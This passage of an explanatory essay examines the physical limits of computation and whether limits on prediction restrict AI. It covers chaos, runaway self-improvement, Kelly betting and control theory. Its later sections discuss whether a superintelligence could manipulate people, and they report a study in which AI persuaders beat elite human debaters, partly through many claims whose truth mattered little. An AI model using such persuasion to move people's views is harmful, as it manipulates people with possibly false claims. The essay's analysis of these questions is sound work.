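at room temperature, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The laws of physics never merge two different microscopic states into one. If a memory cell ends up as 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, the difference must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Rolf Landauer showed that only logical operations that lose information must dissipate at least this much energy. John von Neumann had guessed that all of them must. Flipping a bit doesn't have to dissipate any energy in principle, because flipping it again restores it. The operation AND does, because its inputs can't be recovered from an output of 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible steps, so Landauer's principle sets no absolute limit on how much computing can be done with a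 joule of energy.

But it does matter in practice, because real computers make errors and have to erase them. If Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer erased a bit at every operation, it would give off $3 \times 10^{19}$ watts of heat at room temperature, over a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If it computed reversibly and erased only one bit every ten billion operations, it would still give off three gigawatts, as much as a few large power stations. So a one-kilogram computer that has to stay solid must run far slower than $10^{40}$ operations a second.

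It is also easy to undercount the heat a computation produces. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) describes a machine that copies facts into blank memory with almost no heat. But that excludes the heat from blanking the memory first, and the heat from copying approaches zero only if the copying takes unlimited time.

### Larger computers take longer to coordinate

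Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross Lloyd's ten-centimetre laptop. Each bit could flip about ten billion times in that time, so the computer would have to do most of its work in parallel, without waiting for results from the other side. Compressing the computer reduces the delay. If it were compressed into a one-kilogram black hole, a signal would travel around it in about the time a bit takes to flip. But the black hole would hold only $4 \times 10^{16}$ bits and evaporate in $10^{-19}$ seconds, and nobody knows whether a black hole can be programmed.

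Enlarging a computer has the opposite effect. A computer ten times as wide has room for a thousand times as many parts, but signals take ten times as long to cross it. Light needs 0.04 seconds to cross a machine the width of the Earth and 17 minutes to cross one the width of the Earth's orbit. The parts of the larger machine could compute very fast, but a signal sent from one side to the other and back would take more than half an hour.

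The speed of light leaves plenty of room for minds larger than ours. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light travels 450 km in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could be as well coordinated as a human brain.

### Brains and current chips

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but estimates of how much it computes vary enormously. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared four ways to estimate this. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second are enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. Simulating an actual brain would take more. Estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*,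 range from $10^{18}$ operations a second for a network of spiking neurons to $10^{25}$ for a simulation that includes the cells' metabolism.

The highest figure, $10^{25}$ operations a second, can't measure how much the brain itself computes. If each operation erased even one bit, that rate would be more than a thousand times what Landauer's limit allows on the brain's 20 watts.

NVIDIA advertises $5 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second for its Rubin chip when it runs AI models at 4-bit precision, and about a twelfth of that at 16-bit precision. Real workloads rarely reach these peak speeds. A 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 of these chips, so each accounts for 2.5 kilowatts. By Carlsmith's estimate, the chip performs 50 times as many operations as the brain but uses 125 times as much power. If matching the brain takes $10^{18}$ operations a second, the chip is about 2,500 times less efficient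 than the brain.

Current CMOS chips could still become more energy-efficient. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate a maximum of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule, about 235 times the efficiency that NVIDIA's figures imply for Rubin. They aimed to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

| System | Power | Operations per second |
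|---|---|---|
| Human brain (Carlsmith) | 20 W | $10^{15}$ |
| Rubin chip at 4-bit precision | 2,500 W | $5 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Best possible CMOS chip (Ho and colleagues) | 20 W | $9 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Landauer's limit, one erased bit per operation | 20 W | $7 \times 10^{21}$ |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | Not given | $10^{40}$ |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | $4 \times 10^{26}$ W | $5 \times 10^{50}$ |

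The first three rows count arithmetic operations and the others count changes to single bits, so the gaps are only approximate. A single arithmetic operation usually involves many bits.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) claims that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, only 1.26 times the minimum set by Landauer's limit. If that is right, no machine that erases as many bits could do the same work on much less power. But the result depends on how many operations the brain performs, which is the most uncertain number in the comparison. The paper assumes $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second, each erasing 128 bits. With Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ operations a second, the same method puts the brain's power at about 8,000 times the minimum.

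### What a factor of $10^{30}$ buys

Suppose a computer can run $10^{18}$ steps, which would take a Rubin chip about 20 seconds at one step per operation. A later machine can run $10^{30}$ times as many. How much larger a problem it can solve depends on how the number of steps required grows with the problem's size $n$.

| Steps needed | Largest $n$ with $10^{18}$ steps | Largest $n$ with $10^{48}$ steps |
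|---|---|---|
| $n^2$ | $10^9$ | $10^{24}$ |
| $n^3$ | $10^6$ | $10^{16}$ |
| $2^n$ (every combination of $n$ yes-or-no choices) | 59 | 159 |
| $n!$ (every order of $n$ cities) | 19 | 40 |

If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, the later machine can handle problems $10^{15}$ times larger. With brute-force search, it can handle only 100 more yes-or-no choices, because each additional choice doubles the work.

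Lloyd's laptop could run through every legal chess position in about a second, even if it spent a million operations on each. Its memory would be too small to record the results, since it would have only one bit for every 20 trillion positions. But it couldn't recover the 256-bit seed of the pseudorandom string in the earlier example by trying every possible seed. Even at one operation per seed, that would take several hundred million times the age of the universe. A quantum search would need only about the square root of the number of trials, but doubling the length of the seed would cancel that advantage.

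Genewein and colleagues observe that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every realistic domain. Most progress comes from making the search more efficient, for example by learning which options are worth examining. So a better method can help more than any possible improvement in hardware.

### The energy cost of intelligence

Some recent work tries to connect these limits to intelligence itself. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence $I$ as a weighted score on a finite set of tasks, a simplified version of the Legg-Hutter score, and divides its power consumption $P$ by that score. If the tasks take a time $\tau$, then

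$$\frac{P}{I} \ge \frac{F\,k_B T \ln 2}{\alpha\,\tau},$$

where $F$ is how far the hardware exceeds Landauer's minimum and $\alpha$ is the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that such an $\alpha$ exists. Perrier defends it by arguing that planning requires an agent to discard alternative futures, which erases information. But Bennett's result implies that an agent could in principle avoid this erasure. Nobody has measured $\alpha$, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many watts a superintelligence would need.

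The sequel, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026), is more informative because it examines how knowledge reduces the energy needed to solve a problem. In its main example, a puzzle has 100 yes-or-no variables and its solutions all follow a hidden pattern. Brute-force search through $2^{100}$ combinations would take about $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ joules, roughly what the world uses in two days. A solver that knows the pattern only has to list the 1,024 solutions, which takes about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ joules.

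Perrier assumes that each bit operation uses a billion times Landauer's minimum energy. This seems pessimistic, since a whole 4-bit arithmetic operation on a Rubin chip uses about 20 million times the minimum. But the comparison holds even for perfect hardware. If such hardware erased one bit per combination, the brute-force search would still use about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, about a month's electricity for an American home.

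Perrier also proves that a solver that searches through possible programs gains a speed-up of at most about $2^k$ if it contains $k$ bits of information about the type of problem it is solving. The speed-up in the example is about $2^{90}$, so the solver needs at least about 90 bits. It can get them from only 11 typical solutions, which are enough to reveal the whole pattern.

To estimate how efficiently current models learn, Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models trained on the same text, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. The larger model could compress a billion tokens of new text into 450 million fewer bits, but training it took about 4.4 billion joules more. The improvement was therefore 0.1 bits per joule, compared with $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ at Landauer's limit. The 0.1 figure depends on their choice of a billion tokens, since testing on ten times as much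 text would give ten times as many bits per joule, but no reasonable choice would close a gap of 21 orders of magnitude. They conclude that the diminishing returns from training larger models come from algorithms and engineering, not from thermodynamics.

Storing knowledge also takes a minimum amount of energy. According to *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025), a memory that periodically rewrites its contents must use at least Landauer's minimum energy for every bit at each rewrite. For a million gigabytes, that is about 0.00002 joules, which is also far below what present hardware uses. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) focuses more on actual waste heat, which is orders of magnitude above the minimum and grows as people build more computers.

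### A finite maximum in any bounded region

The Bekenstein bound implies that a region of limited size and energy has a finite number of distinguishable states. Only a finite number of different machines can therefore fit inside it, so on any measure of intelligence at least one of them must score highest. This applies even to Hibbard's scale, which has no top level for machines of unlimited size. A larger region could hold a more intelligent machine, but Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the universe can have performed only a finite number of operations since the universe began.

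This maximum is so far above present machines that it gives no reason to expect AI to level off soon. CMOS chips may become only a few hundred times more energy efficient, but that limit applies to one technology. A chip that erased a thousand bits per operation at Landauer's limit would be about 75 times as efficient as the best possible CMOS chip.

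## What limited prediction implies for what AI can do

The laws of physics allow computers vastly more powerful than today's, but even those couldn't predict whether it will rain on a particular day two months from now. Agents often get what they want without knowing what will happen, though, so limits on prediction don't by themselves show that an agent's power is limited. Several writers argue that these limits do restrict what AI can do in the world, and some say they rule out a runaway superintelligence.

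### Chaos, brains and runaway AI

Heninger and Johnson argue that intelligence has diminishing returns in a chaotic system. An agent that can't predict the system can't use predictions to plan, so extra intelligence is much less useful there. It still has some use, because a superintelligence might be better than people at working out the statistics of the motion.

Their most important example is the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions but not in others. Nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies atom-sized disturbances enough to change what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people, because it couldn't always predict how someone would respond to what it said. This modest claim mainly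 concerns precise control over a long period.

Heninger and Johnson add that chaos could make it much harder to build AI by copying a brain. A modeller would like to replace each neuron with a simple formula, but if neurons are chaotic she may have to simulate their proteins, or even their atoms. A commenter on their LessWrong post replies that brains reliably achieve unlikely things, such as getting people to the Moon, and that chaos can't explain a reliable result. At most it gives the brain a source of randomness, and a computer can use a random-number generator instead. That seems right if the aim is a machine with human abilities. Copying one person accurately enough to predict her thoughts days ahead is much harder, and the commenter accepts that chaos would limit such predictions.

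An article in The Conversation draws the far stronger conclusion that there is "no risk of a runaway AI" if the universe is random and chaotic beyond a certain level of detail. It argues that solving problems requires planning, and planning requires anticipating the future. In such a universe, a growing intelligence must eventually stop getting better at prediction, and the article infers that it must then stop getting more intelligent. The article also gives the counterargument that the universe may be deterministic, as Einstein hoped, and that an advanced AI might discover the hidden variables that make quantum events look random.

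That counterargument may not work. In the best-known theory with hidden variables, David Bohm's, nobody can learn their values well enough to predict outcomes better than the usual quantum probabilities allow. The bigger problem with the original argument is that reaching the limit on one task doesn't stop an agent from improving at others. An AI that forecast the weather as accurately as possible might still get better at mathematics, programming and chip design. The article also gives no reason to think that a system at the limit of prediction would be too weak to be dangerous.

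### AI engineers and AI chief executives

Discussing long-term plans in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that forecasting further ahead at first takes more skill and data. But many real systems become unpredictable at some point, and beyond it a simple rule of thumb does as well as any other method.

Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to have its greatest advantage in work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as software or a bridge design. They expect a smaller advantage in running companies and countries, where it can take years to find out whether a strategy was good, so they say an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI CEO.

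Barak and Edelman also compare AI with humans who have AI help, rather than with humans alone, as is usual. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. The human can ask her advisers to explain each suggestion by its effect on something measurable, such as the market share gained by selling a product at a loss. The AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy as intricate as a long chess combination, which nobody could check in advance. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would help much in a world as unpredictable as ours, so they don't expect the second firm to have an insurmountable lead.

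As evidence, they cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. The average chief executive of a company with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while the average doctor scored 1.2 above it but earned only a third as much. So the people who make long-term decisions aren't the ones with the highest scores. However, in the same data, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in the smallest firms. We would expect this if ability mattered more for bigger decisions, though large firms may just have more candidates to choose from. Differences among Swedish men are also weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

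The argument also applies to both firms. If neither can predict what will happen five years ahead, the advantage may go to the one that notices changes sooner and responds faster. The human chief executive could let her AI systems make the urgent decisions, but delegating more of them would make her firm more like its rival.

### Can a system think its way to better predictions?

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asks whether an AI could rapidly make itself more intelligent. He starts from a formula of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in which intelligence $I$ grows at the rate

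$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R},$$

where $O$ is the effort that goes into improving the system and $R$, the *recalcitrance*, is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the system does most of the work itself, $O$ rises with $I$. With constant recalcitrance, growth is then exponential. But Benthall points out that recalcitrance may rise too, because a system will make the easy improvements first. If $O$ and $R$ both rise in proportion to $I$, growth is only linear. For example, suppose that $I$ starts at 1 and $O = I$. After ten units of time, $I$ is about 22,000 if $R$ stays at 1, but only 11 if $R = I$.

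Benthall considers prediction an essential part of intelligence. A system that learns by Bayes' rule can improve its predictions in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could also start from better prior probabilities, but Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to choose these, because they represent whatever it hasn't learned from data. The fourth way is to get better data, which it can't do just by modifying itself. He concludes that thinking alone won't produce an intelligence explosion.

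The first two limits exist, but Benthall doesn't show that AI systems are near them. Genewein and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year for a decade, or roughly 60,000 in total. The argument about data applies only to a system cut off from the world, whereas many AI systems can search the internet and some can run experiments. Benthall acknowledges that his argument isn't decisive and that the difficulty of getting data and hardware depends on the environment. He recommends worrying less about self-improvement and more about who has access to data.

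In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a broader list of things that limit the returns to intelligence. They include missing data, chaos, human laws and habits, the laws of physics, and the slow pace of the outside world, such as the time cells and animals take to grow. But he thinks intelligence will increasingly find ways around such obstacles, for example by inventing faster experiments. He suggests that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Amodei's company sells AI, and his forecast is a guess, but it shows that someone can accept most of these limits and still expect enormous effects from AI.

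### Plans that don't need the missing fact

The LessWrong commenters' main reply to Heninger and Johnson is that a capable planner avoids depending on facts that nobody can predict. People cope with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it and away from the more chaotic parts of the table. One commenter says that a sensible user would ask a superintelligence for plans that don't require predicting the unpredictable.

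Suppose a mine floods unless at least one pump is running, each pump fails on 10% of days, and nobody can predict which days. With one pump, the mine floods on one day in ten on average. With three, it floods only when all of them fail, which happens on one day in a thousand if the failures are independent. The engineer who installs the extra pumps makes floods rarer without getting any better at predicting when a pump will fail. The extra pumps would not prevent a flood if one power cut stopped all three.

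Sotala describes a fire crew that survived because its lieutenant noticed that a prediction had failed. They were spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but the fire hardly responded, the room was too hot, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant didn't foresee that the floor would collapse, but he knew enough about kitchen fires to see that this wasn't one, so he ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed, because the fire was in a basement he didn't know existed.

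Sotala's main argument is that limits on prediction don't imply that humans are close to those limits. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps. Klein described an economist who predicted fairly accurately how Poland would respond to the introduction of a market economy, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Unemployment rose more slowly than the economist expected because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had promised. Including one more variable might have corrected much of that error, and a machine could track thousands.

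Adding variables to a model doesn't always make it more accurate, because the model also has more to estimate. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had thousands of variables but did little better than a model with four. AI forecasters have so far only roughly matched the best human forecasters, so their results don't yet confirm that much better forecasts are possible.

Sotala also notes that an unpredictable event can have predictable consequences. Superforecasters may be unable to foresee an attack like that of 11 September 2001, but once it had happened, they could have estimated well how likely the United States was to threaten the Taliban with military action. An early version of Sotala's paper said that limits on prediction don't seem to put "much of a meaningful upper bound" on AI in practice. The revised abstract says only that AI could still improve substantially on human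 intelligence, a claim the evidence supports better.

Another commenter objects that an AI could be far more capable than humanity without being omniscient. He imagines one that couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead but could do the work of ten trillion unusually able people, all cooperating and thinking a hundred times faster than normal.

Some goals depend on a fact that can't be predicted. Someone who has to choose next year's winning lottery numbers can't plan around not knowing them. The same is true of the weather for an organiser who must set the date of an outdoor concert a year ahead and can't afford a roof or postpone. Many tasks fall between these goals and those that don't depend on such a fact, and in them a prediction only slightly better than chance is very valuable.

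### What a 52% chance is worth

Suppose a gambler can bet on either side of a series of events at even money, so that she wins or loses exactly her stake, and she picks the right side 52% of the time. Her expected Brier score, a measure used in forecasting contests, is 0.2496, which is barely better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%.

If she stakes a fraction $f$ of her money on every bet, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

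$$g(f) = 0.52\ln(1+f) + 0.48\ln(1-f)$$

per bet. The best stake for long-run growth is 4% of her current wealth, the difference between her chances of winning and losing. This is the *Kelly rule*, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956. It gives a growth rate of 0.0008 per bet. That is tiny, but it compounds, and after 10,000 bets her wealth has typically multiplied by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000.

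| Number of bets | Typical multiple of starting wealth | Chance of making no profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.08 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 2% |

The growth rate of the forecaster's wealth, in bits, is one minus the entropy of a 52–48 event, which is exactly how much lower her log loss is than that of a 50–50 forecast. She can therefore be very close to the accuracy limit and still turn her small advantage into a fortune. This weakens the argument that AI can't gain much from prediction because humans already predict almost as well as possible.

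The table also shows why the number of bets matters. After 100 bets, the gambler still has nearly a 50% chance of having made no profit, and on a single bet her skill makes almost no difference. A government that has to decide once whether to go to war is more like a gambler making a single bet than like a trader with 10,000 small positions. Making many bets helps only if they are largely independent, because bets that all rest on the same mistaken assumption may all lose together.

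The size of the stake is just as important. If she stakes 8% each time instead of 4%, her typical growth falls to about zero. If she stakes 20%, she will typically have lost over 99% of her money after 500 bets, even though every bet was in her favour. If she stakes everything, her first loss leaves her with nothing. An agent therefore can't benefit from a small advantage in prediction if it takes risks it can't recover from.

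Finally, the gambler can profit only if someone accepts her bets at good enough odds. American bookmakers commonly ask customers to risk $11 to win $10, so anyone who is right less than 52.4% of the time loses money. Even in a market without fees, her stakes would eventually grow large enough to move the price against her, and her opponents might start to copy her or refuse to bet.

### Steering what nobody can forecast

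An agent that can keep observing and adjusting has another way to cope with unpredictability. In the simplified pinball game, each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by at least five, so nobody can say where it will go after a dozen bounces. Suppose, however, that a controller can measure the ball and nudge it after every bounce. If we keep track of only one number, its distance $x_k$ from the desired path after $k$ bounces, then

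$$x_{k+1} = 5x_k + u_k + w_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the effect of the controller's nudge and $w_k$ is a small, unpredictable disturbance.

Suppose the controller has narrowed the ball's position to a range 8 mm wide. A sensor divides the range into eight equal parts and reports which one the ball is in, which takes three bits and reduces the uncertainty to 1 mm. The controller nudges the ball so that the middle of that millimetre will land on the desired path. The next bounce stretches the uncertainty to 5 mm, which is still less than the original 8 mm. If the disturbances stay within a range of 1 mm, the uncertainty eventually settles at about 2.7 mm before each measurement, and the controller can keep the ball near its path indefinitely.

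With only two bits per bounce, the sensor could divide the range into four parts. The uncertainty would then grow by a quarter at each bounce, and the controller would lose the ball. The controller needs more than $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, bits per bounce, because the measurements have to remove uncertainty faster than the bounces create it. Control theorists call this the *data-rate theorem*. A simple device can succeed with slightly more feedback than this minimum, but even an unlimited intelligence would fail with less.

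Some of Heninger and Johnson's commenters go further and describe chaotic systems as unusually easy to steer. The sensitivity that makes these systems hard to predict also lets a very small push have a large effect later. But the controller would need to know where the pinball is to within much less than an atom's width to choose its position a dozen bounces later with a single push. Another commenter points out that control therefore requires continual intervention. A chaotic system soon stops doing what the controller wanted once she loses contact with it.

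Slow feedback causes the same problem. If measurements arrive seven bounces late, a disturbance of a thousandth of a millimetre has grown to nearly 8 cm by the time the controller learns of it. She also needs enough force. If her strongest nudge can shift the ball by 4 mm at the next bounce, she can't bring it back once it is more than 1 mm off course, because the next bounce adds more error than she can remove. Many real mistakes also can't be corrected later, such as one that kills a patient.

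Under the theorem, the information needed for control also adds up over every direction in which errors can grow. If errors grow fivefold per step in each of a million independent directions, controlling the system requires 2.3 million bits per step and a way to push it in each direction. This is one reason why being able to control a pinball doesn't mean anyone could control the weather.

Other agents make steering even harder. One commenter notes that people who get faster feedback than an outsider can cancel the outsider's influence without being especially intelligent, and can base some decisions on random numbers the outsider can't foresee. He also suggests that if an AI could influence a person only through continual contact, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to end that influence.

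### Testing the limit on persuasion

Persuasion is a useful test because several sceptics expected little from AI in this area. Barak and Edelman compare it to getting a dog to give up a bone, where being smarter than the dog is only a limited help. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor extend their prediction of a limit near human ability to persuading people to act against their own interests.

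*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against several groups of people in 18,978 online conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

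The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited professional canvassers and ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants to find the most persuasive members of the public. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

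| Human persuaders | Change in attitude compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row uses only the AI's results from the coaching experiment, while the other rows use its average over all the experiments on attitudes. In the first experiment alone, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points.) For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could see how each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which may have been due to chance.

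The AI gained its lead by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. They think the number of factual claims explains most of the AI's advantage, since the groups that made more claims per conversation were more persuasive. The fit isn't exact, because the slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation but only tied with the coached debaters, who made fewer than five.

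Whether the claims were true seemed to matter little. Participants who had heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

These results don't show that an AI can predict individuals. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. To someone who knew only the AI's average, whether any one opponent would switch was about as uncertain as a coin toss. Even if chaos in the brain made it impossible to tell which opponents would switch, a campaign that talked to a million people could still win over more of them by using AI.

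The results better fit Heninger and Johnson's more limited claim about long-term control. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to persuade people to donate money. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

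The experiment contradicts any general claim that people are already about as persuasive as possible in text conversations. It doesn't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because donating up to £1 to a good cause doesn't really go against a person's own interests. They had already made this objection to an earlier study with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. A direct test would measure something like how often people fall for a scam, but researchers can't easily run one ethically if participants could lose a lot.

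Narayanan and Kapoor also allowed their human teams simple automated tools. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-generated text, which also stopped the debaters from pasting paragraphs they had prepared. A good library of prepared answers might have helped the debaters close part of the gap. But a tool that picked the right paragraphs and adapted them to each reply within a second would be doing much of the persuading itself.

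### Foresight, speed, breadth, design and experiment

How much the limits on prediction restrict an AI therefore depends on what success at a task requires. They matter most when success depends on foresight alone, because the agent must commit now, can't adjust later and needs to know about a particular event beyond the prediction horizon. An investor who must choose one start-up today and hold its shares for 30 years is in roughly this position, and even a superintelligence might do only slightly better there than a sensible person.

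Few tasks are so restrictive, and many also reward speed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and that where it matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build narrow tools for the fast parts. The persuasion results are a problem for this view because a conversation doesn't look like a task that depends on speed. Similarly, the chess engine Leela can give human opponents much larger head starts when they have less time to think.

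**Breadth** helps an agent that can read more sources or work on more problems at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends in chips, spending and algorithms lasted another decade, developers could run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy they can run today. That many copies could exploit a huge number of small advantages like the gambler's. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so 10,000 of their decisions may be as risky as a much smaller number of independent bets.

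In **design**, the agent chooses the thing whose behaviour it has to predict. An engineer needs to find only one bridge design that she can show will stand in a storm, and she can add a safety margin for whatever she can't calculate. Better reasoning lets her search more designs and check them more thoroughly. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at this sort of work.

**Experiment** replaces a prediction with a test. Suppose 1% of candidate drugs work and nobody can tell in advance which. A laboratory that tests 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. If an AI could raise the success rate to 3%, it would still be wrong about 97% of its candidates, but the laboratory would need to test only 100 for the same chance of success. If each trial takes five years, however, the laboratory would still have to wait that long for the results.

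Narayanan and Kapoor think that this kind of delay will slow AI down wherever mistakes could do serious harm. AlphaZero could learn from millions of lost games within hours, because losing a simulated game harms nobody. Self-driving cars also improve by driving, collecting data and driving again, but that process took over two decades, because their developers couldn't safely let them learn from millions of crashes. Better simulations can reduce the need for real tests, but someone first has to check the simulations against the real world.
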